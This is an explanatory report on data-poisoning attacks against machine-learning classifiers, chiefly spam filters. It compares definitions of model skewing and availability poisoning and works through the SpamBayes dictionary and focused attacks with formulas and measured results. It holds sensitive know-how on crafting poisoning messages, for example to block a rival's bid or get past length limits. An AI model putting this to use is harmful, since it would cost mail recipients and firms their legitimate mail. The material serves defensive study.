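# Model skewing and availability poisoning: training-data attacks that make classifiers unsure or systematically wrong

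## How classifiers are trained, and where outsiders get in

Model skewing and availability poisoning are forms of poisoning, in which an outsider adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning classifier makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. Model skewing shifts the dividing line between the classifier's categories so that it misjudges some ordinary inputs, usually in the attacker's favour. Availability poisoning makes the classifier so inaccurate on most inputs that nobody can rely on it. Some authors treat the two names as synonyms. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards agency NIST, researchers first demonstrated poisoning on security software, against a generator of worm signatures in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008.

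### From a message to a verdict

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, which the literature often calls "ham". The operator collects messages already marked with the correct category, called the label, and uses a training algorithm, instead of handwritten rules, to find a rule that reproduces those labels.

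The algorithm works on features, measurable properties of a message such as its words or the address it came from. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists features including the sender's IP address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated itself, and what users do with the mail.

Take a toy filter with two features, the number of times "prize" occurs (p) and the number of times "meeting" occurs (m). Suppose training has settled on this sum:

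z = 1.5p − m − 0.5

Logistic regression, a standard method, converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The operator reads the score as the probability that the message is spam. A message with two "prizes" and one "meeting" gets z = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. A message with one "prize" and two "meetings" gets z = −1 and a score of 0.27.

To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold, and the filter marks every message that scores above it as spam. In an example from *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page of Google's machine-learning course, a message that scores 0.51 is marked as spam at a threshold of 0.5 but goes to the inbox at 0.95. The toy message that scored 0.82 would also go to the inbox if the operator raised the threshold to 0.9.

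On a graph with "prize" (p) on one axis and "meeting" (m) on the other, the messages that score exactly 0.5 lie on the straight line 1.5p − m = 0.5. This line is the decision boundary, with spam on one side and legitimate mail on the other. A real filter may have millions of features, so its boundary is a surface that nobody can draw, but it still separates spam from legitimate mail. Changing the threshold slides the line sideways, and changing the weights (1.5 and −1), which come from the training data, tilts it.

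Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual training procedure as a search for the classifier f with the smallest value of

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here x stands for the features of a training message and y for its label. The loss ℓ is the penalty for getting that message wrong, ρ is a penalty for complicated rules, and λ sets the weight of that second penalty. The sum has one term for every training message, regardless of who sent it, so an attacker's message influences the boundary in the same way as an honest one. The procedure also assumes that the training data and the data the classifier is later used on come from the same distribution, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. Someone who controls part of either dataset can break this assumption.

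### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the filter sorts 1,000 messages, of which 200 are spam.

| | Actually spam | Actually legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter marks as spam | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| Filter lets through | 20 | 792 | 812 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The eight legitimate messages in the spam folder are false positives. The 20 spam messages in the inbox are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (180 + 792)/1,000, or 97.2%. Precision is the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, 180/188, or 95.7%. Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches, 180/200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that the filter wrongly blocks, 8/800, or 1%.

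Accuracy overstates how well a classifier works when one category is much larger than the other. A filter that let everything through would be 80% accurate on these messages and catch no spam. Google points out in the same course that if only 1% of the inputs belong to the category of interest, a model that never predicts that category is 99% accurate but useless. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase false negatives, and the right balance depends on which error does more harm. An advertisement in the inbox is a nuisance, but sending a tender to the spam folder may lose the recipient a contract.

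In 2015 Google put spam at about 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox, and wanted mail caught by the filter at 0.05%, according to eWeek's *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts*. The 0.1% is a share of the inbox, not the share of spam that got through. In the table, spam makes up 20 of the 812 messages in the inbox, about 2.5%, although the filter missed 10% of the spam. Kumaran's claim that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware is closer to a statement of recall. These are the company's own numbers, and they are aggregate metrics, which pool everybody's mail, so they would hardly change if the filter wrongly blocked every message from one small firm.

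### When the filter does not decide

The score also shows the classifier's confidence, which is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A score of 0.99 is a confident verdict of spam, while 0.52 is a very uncertain one. Although the estimate can be wrong, an operator can use it to let the classifier abstain when confidence is low, giving no verdict and passing the case to a fallback such as a human reviewer.

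*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) targets SpamBayes, a filter that by default labels a message ham if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Both toy messages would count as unsure under these cut-offs.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can abstain, distinguishes two reasons to do so. The first is ambiguity, when a message falls in a region where the classifier cannot learn the true relation between features and labels. Spam and legitimate mail may overlap there because the features leave out whatever would separate them, or the true boundary may be curved while the classifier can only draw straight ones. More training data fixes neither problem. The second reason is novelty, when the message resembles nothing in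 the training set and any verdict would be a guess.

A classifier should abstain when the expected harm of a wrong verdict outweighs the burden of a human check. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as a check, and a right one does no harm, then a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds one in ten. Referring these cases to people saves labour only while they are rare. Nelson and colleagues regard a legitimate message marked unsure as nearly as bad for the user as one marked spam, since many people will have to search a second folder for it, and a filter that marked everything unsure would save no time. Training also shapes the part of the system that decides when to abstain, so bad data can distort when the classifier abstains as well as its verdicts.

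### Why operators keep retraining

Mail changes too quickly for an operator to avoid training-data attacks by training a classifier once, on data from trusted people. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's defences from inside Google, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report that the source and content of messages in a phishing campaign against one bank's customers can change by the hour.

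Statisticians call such change concept drift. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), a paper on phishing detectors, distinguishes two parts of it. P(x) is how often each kind of message turns up, and it changes when, for example, a new courier firm starts to send delivery notices. P(y|x) is the chance that a message with given features is malicious, and it changes when fraudsters begin to copy those notices word for word. When P(y|x) changes, the operator has to rebuild the model, perhaps with very little new data, and the paper's remedy is to use a weighted mixture of old and new examples. If recent messages get the larger weight, the people who sent them have more influence over the rebuilt model.

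Classifiers can become much less accurate if they are never retrained. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports 400 experiments on classifiers that were left alone, retrained periodically, or retrained only when a detector signalled drift. Classifiers retrained after a signal were much more accurate than those left alone, and only slightly less accurate than those retrained periodically. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists email spam and phishing among the fields where drift degrades classifiers.

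Each round of retraining gives an attacker an opportunity. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. A plant's normal readings drift over time, so operators often retrain these detectors on data collected while the plant is running. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept those signals, and it then misses a real attack.

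### The routes in

Users are the most obvious source of outside data. Gmail's filters learn when people press "Report Spam" or "Not Spam", and attackers can open accounts too. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who automatically created thousands of accounts to send spam from a reputable domain. Such accounts can also be used to label messages as spam or not spam.

The training data also includes messages that users didn't report. Users sometimes correct the filter's mistakes but rarely confirm its correct verdicts, so the operator has to guess which unreported messages were legitimate. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless sampling method could put most of it into the training set labelled as legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues used several heuristics to prevent this but don't specify them.

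Other labels come from machines. Gmail's reputation scores for senders, as Taylor and colleagues describe them, used the results of automatic classifiers as well as users' clicks. In malware detection, an attacker can choose a training example but has no direct control over its label. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, a service that collects suspicious programs, but anti-virus signatures or some other external method supplies the label.

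Finally, developers scrape training data that strangers have written on the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite work suggesting that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

It is hard to establish how many organisations are open to any of this. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was public. However, a company can restrict access to data that it originally took from the open web. Within the 71.6%, only 47.1% used no public data. Adding up the survey's other categories, at least 42% of that group drew some of their training data from public sources, including 10% who drew more than three-quarters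 of it from there. The researchers recruited volunteers, largely through social media and professional networks. Nobody knows what checks the respondents' companies run on public data, so some of these possible openings may be well guarded.

### Poisoning, evasion and the contamination assumption

Spammers' older trick, evasion, is to disguise a message by misspelling the telltale words or adding innocent ones until its score drops below the threshold. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, whereas poisoning changes the model so that an undisguised message may get through.

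Barreno and colleagues give an example of the second method. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two texts contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell them apart. If the filter trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, the pitch may later pass unchanged. The attack requires the filter to retrain before the campaign starts, and it works less well for words such as "Viagra" that are already strong signs of spam.

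Security engineers would say that this spammer has attacked the filter's integrity. A classifier has integrity if attackers cannot get past it to whatever it protects, and availability if they cannot use it to interfere with normal operation. False negatives tend to breach integrity, while false positives tend to breach availability because they block legitimate mail.

An attacker can poison a classifier without breaking into the operator's computers. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can control some of the user's training data, which they call the contamination assumption. The share the attacker controls is the poisoning rate. They argue that common training practices make this assumption easy to satisfy. An organisation that retrains on all its mail will include the attacker's messages. One that labels its training mail by hand will also include them, correctly labelled as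 spam. Even an organisation that retrains only on the filter's mistakes is exposed, because the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

The assumption gives the attacker no access to the filter's code or weights, and no power to choose labels. Vassilev and colleagues list these as separate capabilities, and they call an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. Nelson and colleagues restricted their attacker further. Their attacker writes the body of each message but not its headers, and the filter always trains on the result as spam. That rules out the watch-seller's trick, which depends on a "legitimate" label. They expected an attacker without this restriction to do more damage, for instance by getting spam into the inbox. However, they made the attacker's task easier by leaving out one obvious defence,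 a user who reads through the training mail and removes suspicious messages.

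## What model skewing and availability poisoning mean

The watch-seller wants to get an advertisement into people's inboxes. Another attacker might want to keep a rival's mail out, or to damage the filter so badly that its owner switches it off. Attackers can do all three by poisoning the training data, but security researchers have not agreed on names for the results. Some name an attack after the kind of mistake it causes, some after how many inputs it affects, and some after how the false data got in, so what one researcher calls model skewing, another calls an integrity attack.

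### Who uses "model skewing", and for what

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) bases its definition of model skewing on experience defending Gmail. The attacker pollutes the training data so that the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects moves "in his favor". Spammers who report spam as "not spam" are trying to do this, as is someone who trains a virus scanner to accept a malicious program. Bursztein separates model skewing from feedback weaponization, in which people misuse reports and ratings to make a system treat good content as abusive, perhaps to hurt a competitor or take revenge. He also counts feedback weaponization as data poisoning, but his main example need not involve any training. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its app store rankings, and a store can rank apps by average rating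 without training a classifier on those ratings.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky use "model skewing" more broadly in Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* They divide data poisoning into model skewing, which shifts the decision boundary, and backdoors, which cause mistakes only when a marker appears. For example, if an attacker adds a grey square to training pictures of dogs, the model may start to label any picture with a grey square as a dog. Their definition of model skewing doesn't say that the shift must favour the attacker, so they also apply the term to an attack that gets one company's legitimate mail quarantined. That attack doesn't clearly fit Bursztein's scheme. Like feedback weaponization, it makes a filter reject good mail, but the attacker sends fake spam instead of filing complaints.

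OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, lists model skewing as ML08 in its Machine Learning Security Top 10 for 2023. In its definition, the attacker "manipulates the distribution of the training data" to make the model behave undesirably. Every added example changes the distribution a little, so this definition covers almost any poisoning. OWASP's advice is narrower. It recommends restricting access to feedback loops, verifying that feedback is genuine, and cleaning it before adding it to the training data. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) also describes ML08 as an abuse of feedback, which here means the reports and outcomes that an operator collects from a running system.

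OWASP illustrates model skewing with an imaginary bank whose model predicts loan applicants' creditworthiness. An attacker who wants a loan submits fake feedback indicating that the bank has approved high-risk applicants in the past. The bank's system adds this to the training data, and the retrained model is more likely to favour the attacker. This works if the model learns from past approvals. If it learns from repayments instead, the attacker has to fake those as well. OWASP describes the new predictions as skewed "towards low-risk applicants", which taken literally would hurt a high-risk attacker. Presumably it means that the model now rates more people as low-risk.

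O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes much the same fraud under another name. Someone alters the training labels so that a model awards large loans to people like themselves. This counts as a violation of the model's integrity.

OWASP lists data poisoning (ML02) separately from model skewing (ML08). In one of its ML02 examples, an attacker gets wrongly labelled spam into a filter's training data by hacking the storage system or bribing the people who label messages. A spammer might achieve the same thing by clicking "Not Spam", so the two categories differ in the attacker's route rather than the effect. This division may change, since OWASP describes the Top 10 as a draft that it modifies frequently. The sample risk rating for ML08 also needs correcting, because it describes the attack as both easy to exploit and technically difficult.

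Some sources use these terms even more loosely. The security company Link11 treats "skewing attack" as another name for data poisoning but also includes changes to the input data, which would be evasion. The Axiscoretech blog post *Model Skewing in Production* uses "model skewing" for models that go wrong because their data changed, with no attacker involved.

### NIST's definition of availability poisoning

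The terminology report by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) has no glossary entry for model skewing. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. One such goal is an availability breakdown, which disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system. Poisoning can cause one, but so can an energy-latency attack, in which someone sends queries that slow the model down and make it use far more power.

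According to NIST, availability poisoning typically causes "indiscriminate degradation" of the model on all inputs. An integrity violation makes the model produce predictions that suit the attacker. NIST puts backdoors and targeted poisoning in this category, and both affect only a small set of inputs.

Attacks of intermediate size are harder to classify. NIST discusses subpopulation poisoning, which affects every input that shares certain features, under targeted poisoning, although a subpopulation could be large. It discusses the poisoned detectors in industrial plants under availability poisoning, but the attacker wants a specific result, an undetected attack on the plant, and the detector may otherwise work normally. By NIST's definitions, this looks more like an integrity violation.

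OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a separate guide to AI security, divides data poisoning differently, into sabotage and targeted poisoning. Sabotage causes mistakes on regular inputs. For example, an attacker could label pictures of houses as fighter planes so that an autonomous missile attacks houses. If the mistake happens only for houses with white crosses on their doors, the poisoning is targeted, which OWASP also calls a backdoor. NIST uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks that cause mistakes on a few chosen inputs, which don't need a marker.

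OWASP considers sabotage relatively easy to detect because it affects regular inputs. This seems right for the missile, since a good test set would contain houses. It is less convincing for one small firm's messages, which hardly affect aggregate metrics.

### The three axes of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. On the influence axis, a causative attack uses control over training data to change what the classifier learns, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the classifier already makes. On the security violation axis, an attack violates either integrity, through false negatives, or availability, usually through false positives. Their examples for a spam filter combine the first two axes as follows.

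| | Integrity: harmful mail gets through | Availability: people lose legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Train the filter to accept a coming spam campaign | Train the filter to block normal mail |
| Exploratory | Disguise spam so that the filter misses it | Flood the victim's inbox with unwanted replies |

An attacker can flood an inbox by sending out spam with the victim's address in the "From" line. Bounce messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail. This works even if the filter blocks nothing, which is why Barreno and colleagues write that availability attacks only "usually" depend on false positives.

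Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which aim at a particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of inputs. Two options on each of the three axes give eight types of attack, although the researchers stress that the axes, especially specificity, are continuous.

They express the same distinctions as a cost to the defender, which they add up over all the messages that the classifier judges after training:

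Σ C(x, f(x), y)

C is the cost of giving message x the verdict f(x) when the right answer is y. If 1 stands for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, an integrity attack concentrates the cost on spam classified as legitimate (y = 1, f(x) = 0), and an availability attack concentrates it on legitimate mail classified as spam (y = 0, f(x) = 1). In a targeted attack the cost is high for only a few values of x, while an indiscriminate attack spreads it over many. If C is 1 for every wrong verdict, the sum is the number of mistakes. Accuracy reflects only that number, so it counts a lost tender the same as a lost advertisement.

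The same poisoned data can breach either integrity or availability, depending on the classifier. Barreno and colleagues describe attacks on Polygraph, a virus detector with more than one learning method, in which the attacker adds irrelevant features to the malicious training examples. One method finds features that the malicious examples share and raises an alarm only when all of them are present. The attacker breaches integrity by leaving the irrelevant features out of the real attack, which then gets through. Another method weighs the evidence from each feature, as SpamBayes does with words. It learns to treat the irrelevant features as signs of an attack and blocks harmless traffic that contains them, which breaches availability.

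Barreno and colleagues leave abstention out of this scheme and consider only two verdicts, because most systems make one basic distinction, such as that between spam the user never sees and everything else. They group SpamBayes's "unsure" messages with the legitimate ones because the user will see both. They would therefore count no errors in an attack that moved all of a company's mail from the inbox to the "unsure" folder, even if it caused the staff a lot of trouble.

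"Availability" is the term most likely to confuse readers of these works. Barreno and colleagues use it to describe the direction of the error, so an attack that blocks a single legitimate message can be an availability attack. NIST uses it to describe the loss of the system's service, which poisoning usually causes by degrading the whole model. Spammers who get a filter to accept their mail have skewed the model in Bursztein's terms, but Barreno and colleagues would classify this as an integrity violation.

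### The meanings used from here on

In this report, model skewing means making a classifier misjudge some ordinary, unaltered inputs, and availability poisoning means making it unreliable on most of them. Both attacks move the decision boundary, but a skewed classifier still classifies most inputs correctly.

Both definitions cover errors in either direction, however the attacker got the data in. Model skewing, for example, includes accepting spam and blocking legitimate mail, whether the attacker used feedback buttons, ordinary messages or a stolen password. Needless abstentions also count as harm. An attack that makes a filter unsure about nearly everything is availability poisoning, while one that makes it unsure only about mail from a particular bank is model skewing.

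The breadth of an attack largely determines whether the operator will notice it. Suppose that ten of the 792 legitimate messages delivered by the filter that sorted 1,000 messages with 97.2% accuracy came from one firm. If poisoning makes the filter block all ten, the firm loses all its mail, but accuracy falls only to 96.2%, which an operator might put down to chance. If poisoning instead makes the filter block 600 of the 800 legitimate messages and doesn't change its verdicts on spam, accuracy falls to 38% and users will complain within hours. Barreno and colleagues would call both of these availability attacks. NIST would use that term only for the second, as does this report, which calls the first model skewing, although no set percentage separates the two.

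### Hard cases

Spammers attempt model skewing when they report spam as "not spam", as some have done to Gmail on a large scale. Bursztein and Kaspersky's researchers both use this example, and it also fits OWASP's emphasis on feedback. If nearly all spam got through as a result, the filter would be useless and the attack would have become availability poisoning. Spammers have a reason to avoid this, because users who detect the failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, as Barreno and colleagues point out.

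Availability poisoning can make a spam filter block so much legitimate mail that everyone gives up on it, as in the dictionary attack that Nelson and colleagues devised against SpamBayes. NIST's definition covers this attack because it degrades the whole filter, and Barreno and colleagues' definition covers it because it causes false positives. If an attack caused both false positives and false negatives, NIST would still call it availability poisoning, but Barreno and colleagues would have to call it a breach of integrity as well.

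An attacker who gets a filter to block one firm's mail has skewed the model, as Kaspersky's researchers did when they tried this on their own filter. The firm's messages are a slice, meaning a small, identifiable part of the inputs. NIST would probably call the attack subpopulation poisoning and treat it as an integrity violation. Barreno and colleagues would class it as a causative availability attack, towards the targeted end. The attacker may gain nothing directly from the blocked messages, but a competitor who wins the firm's customers has still moved the classifier's boundary in his own favour.

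A backdoor differs from model skewing because inputs without the marker still get the right verdict. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control over later inputs as well as the training data, since someone has to add the marker to those inputs. But the attacker doesn't always have to add it. In one experiment, Kaspersky's researchers used a date as the marker, which the victim's own mail program would write into its messages when that date arrived. This is still a backdoor, because the planted behaviour depends on the date.

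Sometimes the attacker cares about a single input, such as a tender that a rival is about to send. This is single-target poisoning, which falls under NIST's category of targeted poisoning. An attacker who controls the labels can do it easily by adding several copies of the message with the wrong label, so researchers mostly study the harder clean-label version. Single-target poisoning differs from model skewing because the attacker doesn't want to change any other verdict. The watch-seller is a borderline case. His pitch is a single text, but he may send it to a million people, and training the filter to accept its words could also help other people's watch spam get through.

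Honest labelling mistakes, such as reporting a newsletter as spam after forgetting that you signed up for it, are not poisoning. OWASP, writing about false information in training data, treats accidental falsehoods as a real risk but outside the scope of security. Its ML08 entry is less strict and lists biased data and incorrect sampling among the possible causes of the weakness it describes. The training algorithm cannot distinguish a mistaken label from a malicious one, and the operator may not be able to either. Attackers can make every false label push the classifier's decision boundary the same way, whereas unrelated mistakes partly cancel out. But many honest users can also make the same mistake, for instance if thousands of them report one retailer's newsletter.

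The Axiscoretech post uses "model skewing" to mean concept drift, which can occur without an attacker or false data. Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but in a poisoning attack it lets the false examples take effect.

Training-serving skew is a mismatch between the conditions in which engineers train a model and those in which they use it, and it is present from the first day. Often the cause is a programming fault. Suppose the toy filter's training software counts "PRIZE" and "prize" as the same word, but the live filter counts only the lower-case form. A message with two "PRIZE"s and one "meeting" should have z = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. The live filter finds no "prize", so it calculates z = −1.5 and a score of 0.18, and the message goes to the inbox. A spammer who discovers the fault can exploit it by writing in capitals, but that is evasion, not poisoning. The training data and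 the decision boundary are sound, so the engineers only have to correct the code that counts the words.

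## A worked case: poisoning a spam filter's word counts

Attacks on the word counts inside spam filters go back to about 2004. Graham's *So Far, So Good* (2003) had already noted that spammers were adding innocent words to their messages, though his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks of this kind on the POPFile filter at a 2004 conference at MIT, and he describes them in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). When he padded spam with random words, only 0.04% of it got through. In the other attack, he used a hidden image to find out which messages had arrived, and he had to send one user 10,000 spams to identify a small set of useful words. These attacks were called "Bayesian poisoning" but were mostly evasion, since the added words were meant to get that same message past the filter. Nelson and colleagues instead used added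 words to change what SpamBayes learned.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits a message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and of the header. It records whether a token occurs in a message and ignores how often. Training gives each word w a raw spam score:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain w. The formula compares the share of spam that contains w with the share of ham that does, so a word that occurs in 2% of spam and 8% of ham scores 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2.

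Raw scores are unreliable for rare words, so SpamBayes smooths them:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, x is a neutral starting score and s is the weight of that score. Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1. With these values, a word that has occurred in one spam message and no ham has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75.

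To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, up to a maximum of 150, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent tests. Multiply the scores f(w) of the n chosen words together and call the product u. Then

S = u · Σ (−ln u)^j / j!, summing from j = 0 to n − 1

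This is the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a product no larger than u. It is close to 1 if the words are typical of spam and close to 0 if they are typical of ham. SpamBayes calculates H in the same way from 1 − f(w), so H is high for ham. The message's final score is

I = (1 + S − H)/2

and SpamBayes compares it with the cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.9 to choose between ham, unsure and spam. If half the words point strongly to spam and half to ham, S and H are both low and the score ends up near 0.5.

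### Why correctly labelled spam does harm

In January 2004, mailing-list user vogt (2004) complained in *spam with anti-bayesian parts* about spam that contained two lines of advertising and twenty lines of random words. His filter had put the chance of spam at 70% but delivered it anyway. Zdziarski (2004) replied in the same thread that spammers who did this were making themselves easier to catch, because filters would learn that the added words occurred mostly in spam.

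That is a good defence if the words are gibberish, but Nelson and colleagues turned it into an attack by choosing words that people use in ordinary mail. Checking the labels would turn up no errors, because the attack messages really are spam. But SpamBayes applies a message's label to each word in it. After training on enough spam that contains "invoice" and "Thursday", the filter treats both words as evidence of spam.

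SpamBayes also scores each word separately. If 101 identical messages contain "invoice", they add 101 to its spam count, even though they aren't really 101 independent pieces of evidence. A word's count rises by the same amount whether the message containing it has ten words or 90,000.

Suppose the operator has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain every word. The ham counts stay the same, the total number of spam messages rises to 5,101, and each word's spam count rises by 101.

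| Word's occurrences before the attack | Raw score before | Raw score after | Smoothed score before | Smoothed score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ham, 1 spam | 0.048 | 0.833 | 0.068 | 0.831 |
| 500 ham, 25 spam | 0.048 | 0.198 | 0.048 | 0.199 |
| None | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 |

The first two words start with the same raw score because each is 20 times as common in ham as in spam. After the attack, the rarer word occurs in 2% of spam but still in only 0.4% of ham, so it now looks like a spam word. The more common word occurs in about 2.5% of spam and 10% of ham, so it still points to ham, though less strongly. The rarer word's score passes 0.5 after 20 attack messages, while the more common word's score passes it after 528. A word the filter has never seen, such as the name of a new client, goes from being ignored to being almost conclusive evidence of spam.

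The next table shows what happens to three messages of ten words each, using the smoothed scores.

| Words in the message | Score before | Score after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rarer words | below 0.001 | 0.991 | Spam |
| Five rarer, five commoner | below 0.001 | 0.563 | Unsure |
| Ten commoner words | below 0.001 | 0.020 | Ham |

All three messages scored safely as ham before the attack. For the ten rarer words, u is now 0.831^10, or about 0.16, which makes S almost 1 and H about 0.02. In the mixed message, S is 0.59 and H is 0.46, so they nearly cancel. The same poisoned data therefore makes the filter wrong about one message and unsure about another, depending on how rare their words are.

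### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, drawn from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) collection of 92,189. The collection combines mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. They divided the 10,000 emails into ten parts, trained the filter on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. To imitate an attacker with limited access, they gave the dictionary messages empty headers.

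They used three sources of words. One was simply every possible token, which nobody could fit into a real email but which the researchers could simulate. Another was the 98,568 words of Aspell, a spell-checker's English dictionary. The last was a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. In his dissertation, Nelson also tried a shorter Usenet list. He reports these results for 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set:

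| Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token | 96% |
| 90,000 Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 Usenet words | 19% |
| 98,568 Aspell words | 18% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it contained slang and common misspellings. About 26,600 of its 90,000 words occur in the TREC emails, compared with 16,100 of Aspell's. Even the 25,000-word list did slightly more damage than the dictionary, which is almost four times as long.

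Barreno and colleagues repeated the attack on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is about ten attack messages, and counted "unsure" verdicts separately.

| Attack | Ham marked as ham | Ham marked unsure | Ham marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

With the Aspell dictionary, the filter marked about two legitimate messages as unsure for every one it marked as spam. Only the attack that used every possible token, which is impossible in practice, mostly caused legitimate messages to be marked as spam. The damage was greater than in the larger inboxes, perhaps because a training set of 1,000 messages contains fewer of the words in a new message.

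The attack also increased the share of spam that the filters marked as spam from 80% to at least 98%, because it raises the scores of words in all kinds of mail. An operator who checked only this share would conclude that the filter had improved.

### How small is 1%?

Nelson and colleagues measured their attacks by number of messages, and they acknowledge that the attacks look much larger when measured in words. With 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Aspell attack added seven times as many tokens as the original training set contained, and the 90,000-word Usenet attack added 6.4 times as many. At 1%, both figures would be about half as large. By these figures, ordinary messages averaged fewer than 300 tokens, so each Aspell message was more than 300 times as long.

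An operator could refuse to train on very long messages. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the TREC collection had more than 5,000 tokens, although its compilers had removed many attachments, so real mail may be longer. Nelson replies that an attacker could get a similar effect by splitting the dictionary among several messages, but this takes many more of them. With a limit of 5,000 words, one copy of the Aspell dictionary takes 20 messages, and 101 copies take 2,020, or 17% of the enlarged training set. The rarer word in the example above would then score 0.78 instead of 0.83, because the extra messages also increase the total amount of spam. For the 25,000-word Usenet list, 101 copies would take only 505 messages, or about 5%. A spammer could still send this many messages, but the 1% figure assumes that the filter trains on very long emails.

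Mason (2008) raised the same issue in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. He also thought it might be worth adding one of the researchers' defences, which rejects training messages that make the filter less accurate. The attack reminded him of a 2004 report from Dalhousie University, and he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. Nelson's dissertation reproduces four real emails that look like dictionary or focused attacks. None advertises anything, and three contain many different rare words. It is hard to tell from the emails alone whether anyone meant to poison a filter, and the senders might just have forgotten the advertisement.

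SpamBayes had been downloaded more than 700,000 times when Nelson and colleagues attacked it. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later book chapter about this work, lists three other filters that used the same learning algorithm: BogoFilter, the filter in the Thunderbird email program, and the learning component of SpamAssassin. The filters differ mainly in how they split messages into tokens, but the researchers tested only SpamBayes. Poisoning might affect SpamAssassin's verdicts less, because it also has handwritten rules that don't change with the training data.

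### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block only one message can use a focused attack, which is less wasteful than a dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. If bids follow a standard template, he can copy much of the wording from it. Unlike a dictionary attack, a focused attack doesn't need unusually long messages, so it is harder to spot.

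Barreno and colleagues measured how the attack's success depends on the share of the target's words that the attacker guesses correctly. They again used inboxes of about 1,000 messages and an attack of 1%.

| Words guessed | Target marked as ham | Target marked unsure | Target marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
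| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guesses a third to half of the words in the bid will usually make the filter unsure about it. To get the bid marked as spam, he has to guess nearly all of them. An "unsure" label is enough for him only if the customer's email program moves messages with that label out of the inbox.

Partial guesses work because the attack sharply raises the scores of the words it includes and only slightly lowers the scores of the others. Those scores fall because the attack adds spam that doesn't contain the words. In the earlier example, the score of a word in 500 ham and 25 spam messages would fall only from 0.048 to about 0.047 if the attacker left it out of all 101 attack messages.

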